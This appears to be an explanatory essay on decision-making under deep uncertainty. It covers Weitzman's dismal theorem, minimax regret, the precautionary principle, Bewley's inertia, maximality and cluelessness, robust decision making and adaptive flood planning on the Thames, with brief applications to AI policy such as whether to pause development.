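The table illustrates this with η = 2 and *n* + *k* = 10. Each entry in the last two columns is the probability of a fall multiplied by the value of extra consumption after that fall, relative to the first row. The thin tail comes from a bell curve centred on today's consumption with a standard deviation of 1.

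| *y* | Consumption left | Thin tail (*s* known) | Fat tail (*s* unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.005% | practically 0 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | practically 0 | about 3,100 |

Weitzman then removes the infinity by assuming that consumption can't fall below some minimum needed for survival. He ties that minimum to a number λ, which represents how much society values its own survival, in multiples of yearly consumption. With η = 2, his equations imply that to remove a probability *q* of a catastrophe that ends life, society would pay this share of its consumption:

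share = *q*λ / (1 + *q*λ)

In Weitzman's example, *q* is 0.5% and λ is 1,000, so the share is 83%. The share would be 33% if λ were 100, roughly the figure economists use for an individual life, and 98% if λ were 10,000. The result therefore depends on λ, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

Weitzman combined 22 climate studies and added a rough allowance for gases released by thawing soils. He estimated a 5% chance that doubled carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 10 °C, and a 1% chance that it would do so by more than 20 °C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude". They now look high, because the official likely range for warming from a doubling has since narrowed from 2–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C.

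A physical ceiling on warming wouldn't solve the problem, because the damage at high temperatures is just as uncertain. Many models divide output by 1 + γ*T*², where *T* is the warming, and modellers choose γ to match a guess about the damage at 2 or 3 °C. If 3 °C of warming reduces output by 2.5%, this formula gives a loss of about 53% at 20 °C. Weitzman preferred to multiply output by e^(−γ*T*²), which can match the same guess at 3 °C but gives a loss of about 68% at 20 °C. He thought warming of 10 to 20 °C would effectively destroy the planet as we know it, so even 68% seems too low.

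### Objections to the theorem

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters but concluded that the theorem doesn't apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. According to *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011), the theorem's limits concern both the structure of the uncertainty and people's preferences. If the tail is thin, the expected loss is finite. It is also finite if people put a limit on how bad the worst outcome is. Their behaviour suggests that they do, since they drive to work for a day's wages even though driving carries a small risk of death.

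The economist Robert Pindyck objected in 2011 that it makes little sense for the value of extra consumption to grow without limit. If that value has a ceiling, even a fat tail gives a finite expected loss. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, because it may make moderate disasters more likely. In the table, when consumption falls to 0.7% of today's level, the thin tail contributes about 60 times as much as the fat one. The fat tail contributes more only once consumption falls to about 0.2%.

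Weitzman had anticipated part of this. He accepted that anyone can remove the infinity by adding a limit, as he had done himself, but argued that the answer then depends on that limit, which nobody understands. Two years later, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

The objections rule out the infinite loss, but the finite answer is still unreliable, since society could pay 33% or 98% of its consumption depending on the value of λ. The theorem is therefore better evidence that such calculations are sensitive to their assumptions than that society should spend nearly everything on one danger. Weitzman asked whether applying it too literally would "freeze all progress", and said that he didn't know the full answer.

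### Three ways to choose

Weitzman's method requires a probability for every outcome, including ones nobody has observed, but some decision rules don't. Suppose a government can leave a new technology unrestricted, introduce staged limits that it loosens as tests succeed, or halt the technology. The technology may turn out to be benign or dangerous. The payoffs in the table are invented.

| Policy | Payoff if benign | Payoff if dangerous | Expected value with a 5% chance of danger | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
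|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 100 | −200 | 85 | −200 | 220 |
| Staged limits | 80 | 0 | 76 | 0 | 20 |
| Halt | 10 | 20 | 10.5 | 10 | 90 |

A government that maximises expected value weights each payoff by its probability. It chooses no limits if the chance of danger is 5%, staged limits if the chance is above about 9%, and a halt if it is above about 78%. The main objection is that the government may have no good basis for the 5%. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave estimates of extinction risk both above and below 9%, so disagreements of that size could easily change the choice.

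If the government looks only at the worst payoff of each policy and picks the best of these, it chooses the halt, which never yields less than 10. This rule, known as maximin, requires no probabilities, but it also ignores any that the government has. The government would choose the halt even if the chance of danger were one in a billion. Compared with staged limits, it would give up 70 in the likely case to improve its worst case from 0 to 10.

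Regret is the gap between what a policy yields and what the best policy would have yielded in the same circumstances. For instance, if the technology is dangerous, the halt is the best policy and yields 20. Setting no limits yields −200, so its regret is 220. A government that follows minimax regret picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which here is staged limits.

This rule has an odd weakness, because adding a policy that the government would never choose can change its decision. Suppose an adviser proposes a crash programme of defences that would lose 150 if the technology is benign and gain 120 if it is dangerous. The best payoff in the dangerous case is now 120, so the largest regret rises to 120 for staged limits and to 100 for the halt. The government rejects the crash programme, whose largest regret is 250, but switches from staged limits to the halt even though neither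 policy has changed.

The rules also respond differently to a wider range of outcomes. If the payoffs from setting no limits were 110 and −390 instead of 100 and −200, the expected value would still be 85 with a 5% chance of danger, but the worst payoff would be almost twice as bad and the largest regret would rise from 220 to 410. A government that uses expected values becomes more cautious only if the wider range lowers the average payoff, as it does when damage is convex. Under the other two rules, a worse extreme counts against a policy regardless of the average.

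### A hundred climate models

In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) compared averaging and minimax regret on 100 versions of a climate-economy model. They combined five scenarios for population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two sets of costs for cutting emissions and five damage formulas. They calculated the best emissions path for each version, then tested every path in every version.

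The path with the smallest maximum regret reached zero emissions in 2050. The path that maximised average welfare, with every version given equal weight, reached zero nearly 30 years later. Peak warming under the first path was between 1.8 and 2.6 °C, depending on the version. Across all combinations of paths and versions, it went as high as 5 °C.

Minimax regret favoured fast emissions cuts because emitting too much caused far more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the ideal amount caused four times as much regret on average as emitting that much less. The largest regret from emitting too much was about 15 times the largest from emitting too little. The worst cases came from a formula in which warming permanently slows economic growth, whereas the other formulas assume that it reduces output only in the year of the damage.

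The result therefore depends heavily on the most alarming formula on the list. That formula also implied, implausibly, that warming would eventually make cold countries such as Mongolia and Finland thousands of times richer, so Rennels and colleagues capped such gains at 500% of normal output. They needed some cap to get sensible results, but minimax regret gives great influence to the models whose extreme results are hardest to trust.

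Rennels and colleagues also considered a narrower range of costs than of damage. Their two sets of costs came from the same earlier model and differed only in when people could start removing more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit. Including some cases in which fast cuts turned out to be very expensive would have raised the regret from cutting too quickly. The paths were fixed, so nobody in the model could learn and adjust. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They found the same general pattern with a higher discount rate.

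The gap of nearly 30 years may not come mainly from the choice of rule. Rennels and colleagues also looked for the path with the lowest average regret, which also reached zero in 2050. They present this as a sign that the finding doesn't depend on the exact form of regret. But with equal weights, average regret ranks the paths in the same order as average welfare, because the best achievable welfare in each version is a fixed number.

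So averaging the versions also leads to zero emissions in 2050 if the choice is limited to the 100 candidate paths. It leads to the later date only when the computer is allowed to construct a new path. The study applied minimax regret only to the candidate paths, so it doesn't show how much of the gap would remain if new paths were allowed there too. The two rules differ more clearly after 2050, when minimising the largest regret means removing carbon from the air decades sooner than minimising the average does.

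### The precautionary principle

Lawmakers and campaigners appeal to the precautionary principle more often than to regret. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe its simplest form: if an activity might cause harm and the size of the harm is uncertain, people should act to avoid it. Anyone who wants to continue the activity has to show that it is harmless.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction. Approving a new drug may expose patients to side effects, but refusing it may leave them to die of the disease. Closing nuclear power stations avoids the risk of an accident but may increase pollution from coal. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of these risks and overlook others.

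His objection works against versions of the precautionary principle in which any possible harm is enough to justify precaution. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), limited the principle to cases in which it is reasonable to choose the option with the best worst case. In these cases, the people deciding have no reliable probabilities and care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and the alternatives have unacceptable possible outcomes. The threats must also be realistic, which rules out imagined disasters from dropping a pencil.

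In the example with three policies, Gardiner's conditions don't support the halt. The halt guarantees 10, but staged limits could yield 80, and most people would care about the difference. The worst outcome under staged limits is 0, which is probably acceptable. The conditions would fit better if the technology offered only a small convenience and might destroy a country's food supply. Gardiner's conditions make the principle much more sensible, but it then applies to far fewer cases, since people rarely accept severe risks for gains they hardly want.

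Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), answers Sunstein more directly by requiring a precaution to pass the same test as the activity it is meant to prevent. If weak evidence of serious harm is enough to restrict a technology, then equally weak evidence that the restriction would cause serious harm is enough to reject the restriction. Among the precautions that pass, Steel recommends the less costly ones.

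Suppose that the test rules out any policy with a plausible chance of losing more than 100. The policy of no limits fails, while staged limits and the halt both pass. Staged limits lead to a smaller loss if the technology is benign, so Steel's version would favour them. If every policy failed, the government would have to raise the standard of evidence or the threshold for harm until at least one passed. The result therefore depends heavily on which outcomes the government judges plausible, and people who disagree about the underlying models will probably disagree about that too.

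### When delay can also be dangerous

In his 2009 paper, Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen catastrophes that might be comparable with climate change. He thought each might deserve its own analysis but found climate change more worrying, though he admitted that this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition". Whether his results and the others apply to AI depends partly on what kind of quantity is uncertain.

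Many estimates of AI risk are probabilities of a single outcome, such as human extinction. The argument from convex damage doesn't apply to them. The expected loss is the same whether the chance of extinction is definitely 3% or equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The argument could apply to the number of AI agents acting outside anyone's control, if each additional agent makes the others more dangerous. But nobody has measured this relationship for AI, and the benefits of more capable systems might also be convex.

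The dismal theorem favours restricting AI only if catastrophe is much more likely without the restriction than with it. A restriction might itself cause a catastrophe, for example by letting less careful developers take the lead or by delaying a defence against a pandemic. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.5% either way, a society that gave up 83% of its consumption for the restriction would be no safer. Weitzman raised a similar problem about nuclear power and geoengineering, which might reduce warming but carry fat-tailed risks of their own. The choice then depends on which of two small probabilities is larger, and both are very hard to estimate.

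The other two rules are just as sensitive to the dangers of delay. Suppose the example with three policies has a third possibility, in which a careless rival builds the technology first if the government holds back. In that case, no limits yields 100, staged limits yield 40 and a halt loses 250. Staged limits now have the best worst case and the smallest maximum regret. But if even a short delay lets the rival win, so that staged limits lose 220, both rules favour no limits. Someone who believes, like Tyler Cowen, that hesitation would give China the lead could therefore use these supposedly cautious rules to argue for going ahead.

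Smaller harms from delay, such as getting a useful product a year late, don't have this effect, but larger ones might. On Bostrom's assumptions, the harm from deaths due to old age and disease during a wait for superintelligence can be comparable to the danger of superintelligence itself. Someone who rejects those assumptions can still accept that delay would lead to deaths, but think extinction is so much worse that the harm from a short delay hardly matters.

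A study of AI like the one by Rennels and colleagues would therefore need a wide range of models of the harm from delay as well as the harm from AI. If researchers included twenty ways for AI to cause a disaster and only one modest estimate of the harm from delay, minimax regret would favour delay almost automatically. The opposite imbalance, with twenty ways to lose a race and one modest estimate of the harm from AI, would make it favour speed.

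## Can uncertainty leave no option better than doing nothing?

Suppose a project will gain 10 if some condition holds and lose 10 if it doesn't. If *p* is the chance that the condition holds, the project's expected value is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. A forecaster who can't justify one set of weights for her models may say only that *p* lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The expected value then lies between −4 and +4. Doing nothing is worth 0, so she can't say whether the project is better or worse than doing nothing.

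The two options aren't tied either. If they were, a small bonus would settle the choice. A bonus of 1 moves the project's expected value to between −3 and +5, which still leaves it unranked. (Minimax regret doesn't help here, because each option could fall short of the other by 10.)

### Staying with the current plan

Economists usually assume that a person can rank any two options, or is indifferent between them. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper he first circulated in 1986, drops that assumption. A person in his theory has a set Π of admissible probability distributions, and prefers option *x* to option *y* only if *x* does better on average under all of them:

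*x* is preferred to *y* if and only if E_π[*x*] > E_π[*y*] for every π in Π

This rule leaves many pairs of options unranked, so Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that people keep to the status quo unless they prefer something else. They would turn down the project because it loses 4 on average if *p* is 0.3.

Bewley thought his theory explained why people so rarely bet. If two people each assigned a single probability to an event and their probabilities differed, they could find odds at which both expected to profit. Yet people often disagree, and few bet outside casinos and racetracks. In Bewley's theory, they bet only if one person's lowest probability is above the other's highest. Someone with a range of 0.3 to 0.7 and someone with a range of 0.5 to 0.9 disagree, but there is no bet both would accept.

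Now suppose the project is already running. Stopping it avoids an average loss of 4 if *p* is 0.3, but gives up an average gain of 4 if *p* is 0.7. Stopping is therefore better under some probabilities but not all, so a government following the same rule would keep the project going. Two governments with the same beliefs and prospects would do opposite things because one started earlier.

The status quo in this theory is whatever the person was already planning to do, which may involve a lot of activity. If a government has scheduled a ban for January, doubt about the ban's effects wouldn't be enough reason to call it off.

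Bewley calls inertia "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality", and says it would be equally rational to choose something that can't be ranked against the starting point. He argues that inertia simplifies life and protects people from a trap called a money pump. Someone who can't rank owning the project against having nothing might give it up. She might then take it back for a fee of 1, since she can't rank the project minus the fee against having nothing either. She would then have what she started with, less the fee, and could repeat the cycle. A person with inertia avoids this by refusing the first swap.

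But if she foresees both swaps, she can protect herself without inertia by comparing whole plans, because keeping the project is better than ending up with the project minus 1, whatever *p* is. Inertia is more useful to people who don't foresee new offers.

It can also leave them worse off. Bewley gives the example of a person who borrows against a future income of either 3 or 5, and thinks the chance of the lower income is between 1/6 and 1/3. There is a small chance that someone will later offer her insurance. If she ignores that possibility, she may borrow an amount that gives her no clear reason to accept the insurance when it is offered. She would have done better on average, under every probability in her range, if she had planned to borrow slightly more and buy the insurance if she could.

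### A rule that permits either choice

Without inertia, Bewley's theory still rules out any option if another available option has a higher expected value under every probability distribution in the set. All other options are permissible. Philosophers call this the maximality rule. The table compares the two rules for three projects, with *p* between 0.3 and 0.7 in each case.

| Gain or loss | Expected value | Inertia, project not started | Inertia, project running | Maximality |
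|---|---|---|---|---|
| +30 or −10 | 2 to 18 | Start | Continue | Must do it |
| +10 or −10 | −4 to 4 | Don't start | Continue | Either |
| +10 or −30 | −18 to −2 | Don't start | Stop | Must not do it |

The rules differ only in the middle row, where the range of expected values includes zero. A wide range of probabilities can still leave a clear choice if the payoffs are lopsided enough.

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) finds maximality attractive because it doesn't impose a preference where the person has none. He contrasts it with a more pessimistic rule that ranks options by their lowest expected value. That rule would reject the middle project, and would stop it if it were already running, because its lowest expected value, −4, is less than 0. The rule gives a definite answer whether or not the project has started, but Mogensen objects that nobody is rationally required to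 act as if the worst estimate were correct.

Maximality also has an awkward consequence, pointed out by the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose someone offers you two bets, one after the other. The first pays 15 if the condition fails and costs 10 if it holds. The second pays 15 if the condition holds and costs 10 if it fails. Each has an expected value between −2.5 and +7.5, so maximality lets you decline each one, even though taking both guarantees a gain of 5. Inertia is worse here because it requires you to decline both if the bets come as a surprise.

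Judging the bets together avoids this problem, because taking both is better than taking neither under every probability. A government could make the same mistake by considering proposals one at a time and rejecting each because it might do harm. Two measures that hedge each other may be clearly better than doing nothing even if neither is on its own.

*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* raises the further objection that no sharp boundary separates plausible from implausible probabilities, so what maximality permits can depend on an arbitrary decision about which outliers to include. Suppose a project gains 22 with probability *p* and otherwise loses 10, so that it breaks even when *p* is 0.3125. The project is optional if the range for *p* starts at 0.3 but compulsory if it starts at 0.32, and nobody can judge the lower end of a range that finely. This is a good reason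 to distrust the rule when a conclusion depends on one extreme distribution, though it matters less when the break-even point is near the middle of the range.

### Consequences that nobody can trace

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that almost any action has consequences so extensive that nobody can say whether they are good or bad overall. His target was consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences.

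MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* sets out the argument as follows. Acts that affect which people will exist usually have vast effects that nobody can trace. Many of the most important acts are of this kind, and many trivial acts help bring such acts about. So the consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total, and if the total is what matters, we have no idea what to do.

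Mogensen illustrates this with a German priest's story about his predecessor as director of music at the cathedral in Passau. As a boy, the predecessor had pulled another child out of the Danube, and he said the child was Adolf Hitler.

Greaves (2016) explains in *Cluelessness* why the effects of an action don't fade with time. Suppose you help an old woman across the road. You and she then delay other people by a few seconds, and they delay others. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is very likely to change which child they conceive. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of your helping the old woman.

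The good and bad effects probably won't cancel out either. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, their total will be on average about 80 away from zero, and that distance grows with the number of effects. The benefit to the old woman is very small by comparison.

Lenman's claims about the size of the effects hold up well, but his argument also depends on a step from not knowing how things will turn out to having no reason to prefer one act. Greaves rejects that step for cases like this one, which she calls simple cluelessness. For every story in which helping the old woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. If you give both stories the same probability, together they add nothing to the difference in expected value, even though the actual effects don't cancel, so the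 benefit to the old woman decides the matter.

Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, under which people should treat possibilities as equally likely when they have no evidence favouring any of them. The principle gives contradictory answers when people can divide up the possibilities in different ways, as Scott Alexander's rule for total ignorance did. Greaves accepts that an unrestricted version is false, but argues that some restricted version must be true, because without one we couldn't say that a coin we know nothing about has an even chance of landing heads. She admits that nobody has worked out exactly what the restrictions are. Her reply is still convincing in the old woman's case, because each story has an exact mirror image and no other way of dividing up the possibilities looks more natural.

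### Malaria nets and a child's wish

An action's possible indirect effects are no longer symmetrical when people have specific reasons to expect good effects and other specific reasons to expect bad ones. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. It occurs when there are some reasons to think that one option's unforeseeable effects will tend to be substantially better, some reasons to think the same of the other option, and it is unclear how to weigh them against each other.

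Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out insecticide-treated nets. Those who recommend it mainly count the deaths it prevents among young children. But saving children may also increase the population, because the survivors have children of their own, though parents may respond by having fewer. A larger population may strain the environment or produce more inventions. Foreign funding for health care may also make governments less inclined to provide it. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so no version of the principle of indifference justifies treating them as balanced.

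Greaves notes that some people who like the idea of effective giving hold back, or give less than they otherwise would, because they want more confidence that they are doing good.

Mogensen turns complex cluelessness into a formal argument. He compares the nets with Make-A-Wish, an American charity that spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. The malaria charity can save a young child's life for about $4,500. The comparison looks easy, but he argues that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the nets. He has three premises:

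- Nearly all the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their effects on the very long run.
- The evidence about those effects is so poor that a rational donor should have a range of probabilities, wide enough for at least one of them to favour Make-A-Wish.
- Maximality is the right rule, or at least nobody can rule it out.

Even a tiny uncertainty about extinction risk can leave it unclear whether a donation is better than doing nothing. Mogensen cites an estimate by Nick Bostrom that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, a change in risk of 10⁻¹⁶ is worth one life. Suppose that a donation saves one child, and that the donor thinks its effect on humanity's chance of survival is between −10⁻¹⁵ and +10⁻¹⁵. The donation's expected value in lives is then between 1 − 10 and 1 + 10,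 or from −9 to +11.

The conclusion depends mostly on the second premise. If the donor's range ran from −10⁻¹⁷ to +10⁻¹⁵ instead, the expected value would be between 0.9 and 11, and she ought to give. Mogensen admits that he can't prove a rational donor's probabilities must be so spread out. Philosophers have no accepted theory of how wide a range should be for a given body of evidence, so he relies largely on intuition. The conclusion depends less on maximality. With only two charities to choose from, a stricter rule, which permits an option only if it is best under at least one probability, gives the same answer.

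Mogensen is inclined to believe that the usual rankings are right, but says he can't find a decision theory that supports them while counting long-run effects and adequately accounting for the uncertainty. He doesn't think his argument shows that the two charities are equally good.

Greaves is less sure that complex cluelessness is a serious problem. Choosing a degree, changing jobs, having children and giving up coffee all meet her three conditions for it, as does a government's decision about taxes or war. Most people settle such questions somewhat arbitrarily and aren't much bothered. She calls constant paralysis over them a pathology, and suggests that excessive worry about charity may be one too. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. The boundary is certainly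 blurred, since someone who thought about the simple case of the old woman for long enough could probably find a few systematic effects there too.

### Outcomes that nobody has imagined

The arguments so far concern consequences that people can describe. *The Challenge of Unawareness*, Anthony DiGiovanni's 2025 essay series, also covers consequences that nobody has thought of. According to *A note against the maximality rule*, which disputes his conclusions, DiGiovanni wants people to express their beliefs as sets of probabilities and to choose by maximality.

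Unlike Mogensen's argument, an argument from unawareness must also assume that our list of possible outcomes is badly incomplete and that the missing outcomes could matter as much as the listed ones. This is plausible. For example, nobody in 1900 could have listed the ways computers would affect the risk of war. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal* objects that Mogensen left out such unknown considerations, and so made it easier for sceptics to say that a donor's range should be narrower.

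Unawareness can change even a choice that looked easy. The project that gains 30 or loses 10 has an expected value between 2 and 18, so maximality required it. Suppose the forecaster learns nothing new about the project but now reserves a 1% probability for consequences that nobody has imagined, and thinks their average value could be anything from −10,000 to +10,000. That adds between −100 and +100, so the expected value now lies between about −98 and +118, and the project becomes optional.

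The conclusion depends on how she treats the 1%. If she has no idea whether the unimagined consequences would be good or bad, she could assume they cancel out, which would make the project compulsory again. A defender of the argument can answer that this works only for stories with an opposite that offsets them, and that nobody can check this for a story nobody has thought of. But then the size of the missing consequences is also a guess, and the forecaster could make any choice look optional by guessing high enough. Unawareness is therefore a strong reason to widen a range, but it gives little support for any particular width.

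### Using a single number

Someone who thinks that a rational person always assigns a single probability to each claim can reject the problem. Greaves considers a sceptic who says that each person should simply settle on a probability and act on the resulting expected value. She allows that the sceptic may be right.

A contributor to the forum discussion *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?* makes a similar complaint about forecasts, arguing that a forecaster who reports a range of 10% to 40% should have combined her analysis into one figure, perhaps 30%, or said when each end applies. In the second case, a reader with no opinion about how likely those conditions are would weight both ends equally and use 25%. The reply was that this is an objection to ranges of probability, not to maximality as a way of acting on them.

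A forecaster who averages two models has allowed for model uncertainty but still has a single number. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that someone with an indeterminate belief, represented by a range, instead suspends judgement about how to weigh the considerations at all.

Using a single value for *p* avoids the trap with the two bets and always gives an answer. But for the project that gains or loses 10, the answer is yes at 0.51 and no at 0.49, and a forecaster who could only narrow *p* to between 0.3 and 0.7 has no grounds for choosing between those numbers.

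The dispute matters less for deciding what to do than for being honest about the evidence. If someone picks any number in her range and takes the option that is best according to that number, maximality will always permit her choice. She can therefore use a single number to decide while admitting that another would have been just as reasonable, but she can't tell people who chose differently that the evidence was against them.

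### Leaving the distant future out

Another reply is that people should ignore whatever they can't foresee. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hajek considers a version of this as one of three possible ways to rescue consequentialism. It counts only an action's short-term consequences, described without too much detail. A donor would then compare saving a life with granting a wish, and give the money for bed nets.

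For effects with no known tendency in either direction, ignoring them leads to the same choice as assuming they cancel out. Ignoring effects is harder to defend in cases of complex cluelessness, because the donor has some evidence about them and her choice could depend on where she stops counting. If she includes effects on population over 50 years but not over 200, she needs a reason for the cut-off. An official may have one, since a health ministry is responsible for its patients and not for everything that happens in the long run, but someone who sets out to do the most good possible can't appeal to such a limited responsibility.

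Other replies defend consequentialism but, even if they are right, don't help the donor decide where to send her money. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than general scepticism troubles people who believe in a real world outside their minds. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, argues that what matters doesn't depend on whether we can keep track of it.

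### "Nothing is better" and "doing nothing is better"

Even if none of these replies works and the donor or the government can't rank its options, it would still have no argument for doing nothing, because the lack of a better option doesn't make inaction better. One option is better than another only if it does better under every admissible probability. By that standard, neither the project that gains or loses 10 nor inaction is better than the other.

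Greaves considers three rules for people who assign ranges of probability, and none of them favours inaction. The permissive rule, like maximality, allows both starting the project and leaving it alone. The restrictive rule forbids any option that another beats under even one probability in the range, so it forbids both. Under the third rule, there is no definite answer about whether either is permissible.

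Doing nothing also has consequences that last as long and are as untraceable as those of acting. Walking past the old woman affects who meets whom just as much as helping her does, so cluelessness is no more a reason against helping her than against walking past.

*A note against the maximality rule* gives an example from AI policy, in which someone thinks there is a 45% to 65% chance that a pause in AI development would lower the risk of human extinction. Suppose that the pause would otherwise raise the risk by the same amount. Its expected benefit then ranges from −10% to +30% of that amount. From these figures, she can't say that either pausing or carrying on is better. Under Bewley's rule, she would oppose both starting a pause and ending one already under way.

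When the project and doing nothing are unranked, she needs a further reason to choose doing nothing. The project's cost can be that reason if it is large enough. If the project that gains or loses 10 also costs 1, its expected value lies between −5 and +3, so it remains unranked. Only a cost above 4 makes doing nothing better under every probability she considers. She might instead appeal to a reason other than consequences, such as a promise, a legal duty or people's right to be left alone. Such reasons can be decisive when the expected consequences don't settle the matter, but they can also favour acting, as when a government has promised to build a flood barrier.

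## How can a plan be made without relying on one forecast?

A planner who can't tell which forecast is right can look for a plan that works acceptably under many of them. Researchers at RAND developed a method for this called Robust Decision Making. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged its combat modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying that their computer simulations were meant to give insight, not predictions. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) similarly describes the later method as a way to make better decisions without better predictions.

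### Testing plans until they fail

The people involved first set out their goals, the plans they could follow, what they don't know, and the models that connect these. Analysts then test each plan under many combinations of assumptions, often thousands, and look for what the failures have in common. They revise the plans to deal with those failures and test them again.

Suppose an electricity company expects a shortage of power between year 10 and year 50. The storage device from the earlier examples would end the shortage at a cost of 20, but it may arrive in 10 years (model A), in 40 years (model B) or never. Until it arrives, the company can buy emergency power for 4 a year. It could also build a power station for 40, whose fuel will cost either 0.5 or 2 a year. The company can afford to spend 90 in total. The table shows each plan's cost, ignoring interest.

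| Plan | A, cheap fuel | A, dear fuel | B, cheap fuel | B, dear fuel | Never, cheap fuel | Never, dear fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the device | 20 | 20 | 140 | 140 | 160 | 160 |
| Build the station | 60 | 120 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| Build it, then switch to the device if that saves money | 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| The same, with a cap on the fuel price | 65 | 65 | 65 | 85 | 65 | 85 |

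Waiting fails whenever the device is late. Building the station fails whenever fuel is expensive, even if the device arrives early, because the company keeps burning fuel. The third plan fails only when fuel is expensive and the device is late or never comes. In a real study, a computer searches the results for simple descriptions like this of when a plan fails. The company now knows it needs protection against expensive fuel when the device is late, so it pays 5 for a contract that caps its fuel cost at 1 a year. This fourth plan stays within 90 in every case.

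Nobody had to say how likely model A was. But if model A is right, the fourth plan costs 45 more than waiting. If the company treats the other two possibilities as equally likely, and cheap and expensive fuel as equally likely, waiting is cheaper on average only when the chance of model A is above about 63%. People who can't agree on that chance may still agree on whether it is above 63%.

Burton and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind on India's electricity policies. Their model was too slow to run thousands of times, so they trained an emulator, a fast statistical imitation of it. Policy packages that included a partial phase-out of fossil fuels performed better across the range of conditions, but even these often fell short when construction and grid connection took longer. In the global results, such delays mattered more than regional price policies, including policy reversals in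 the United States. A government that wants a robust plan might therefore do better to speed up grid connections than to adjust a subsidy.

However, those runs only varied the inputs of one model. The electricity company's six cases test model uncertainty better in this one respect, because they include models that disagree about how the technology develops.

### Good enough under most models

This method follows the rule of robust satisficing, which is to choose a plan that is good enough under as wide a range of models as possible. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling for an acceptable option instead of searching for the best one. The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad (2022) defend the rule in *Tough Enough?* but take two objections to it seriously.

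One problem is that the rule may still depend on probabilities. If the electricity company counts the cases in which each plan succeeds, waiting succeeds in two of the six and building the station in three. If an analyst then replaces model A with five close variants, in which the device arrives in 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12 years, waiting succeeds in ten of the 14 cases and building in seven. The near-copies have reversed the ranking, much as they can distort an averaged forecast. Counting cases amounts to treating them all as equally likely, which is the kind of judgement the method was meant to avoid.

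Mogensen and Thorstad defend the rule partly by drawing on voting theory. In the simplest version, each model is treated as a voter who approves every plan that is good enough under that model, and the plan with the most approvals wins. This method doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely each model is to be right, but someone still has to decide which models get a vote, and adding close variants of model A effectively gives it extra votes. The problem disappears if a plan succeeds in every case, as the company's fourth plan does.

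The other objection is that settling for "good enough" seems arbitrary when one could look for the best plan and still take robustness into account. The strength of this objection depends on where the limit comes from. If the company would go bankrupt by spending more than 90, the difference between 85 and 95 matters far more than the difference between 65 and 75, and the rule reflects that. The rule is much harder to defend if an official picked 90 because it was a round number. With a limit of 130, three of the four plans would pass, and the rule would give the company no way to choose between them.

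The rule also doesn't measure how badly a plan fails. A cost of 95 and a cost of 95,000 both count as one failure, whereas minimax regret would treat them very differently. Planners who face a possible catastrophe can add a second, stricter requirement, such as a limit on the loss a plan may risk under any plausible model. They then have to decide which models are plausible, which is also a difficulty in applying the precautionary principle.

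### Moving the dates on the Thames

A plan can also change as events unfold. With adaptive pathways, planners work out several sequences of action, choose signs to monitor, and decide in advance which findings would make them speed up, slow down or switch sequences. London's flood defences are a well-documented example.

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, and its partners published the first Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The estuary's flood defences protect 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion, according to *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the agency's review of the plan's first decade. They include 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and the Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river that closes to keep out unusually high tides.

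The plan fixes how high the defences must be at each stage but lets the dates change. If forecasts of sea-level rise go up, the Environment Agency brings the dates forward, and if they go down, it can wait longer. The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences and the number of people at risk. It checks them every five years and updates the plan every ten, as set out in its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

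One of the preset limits is an average of 50 barrier closures a year. If the gates closed more often than that, engineers would have too little time to maintain them. With higher walls upstream, the agency could leave the gates open during more high tides. By 2021 the barrier had closed almost 200 times in nearly 40 years, or about five times a year, which is well below the limit. But raising the walls takes years, so the agency can't wait until closures reach the limit. It forecasts when that will happen and works back from that date to decide when to start.

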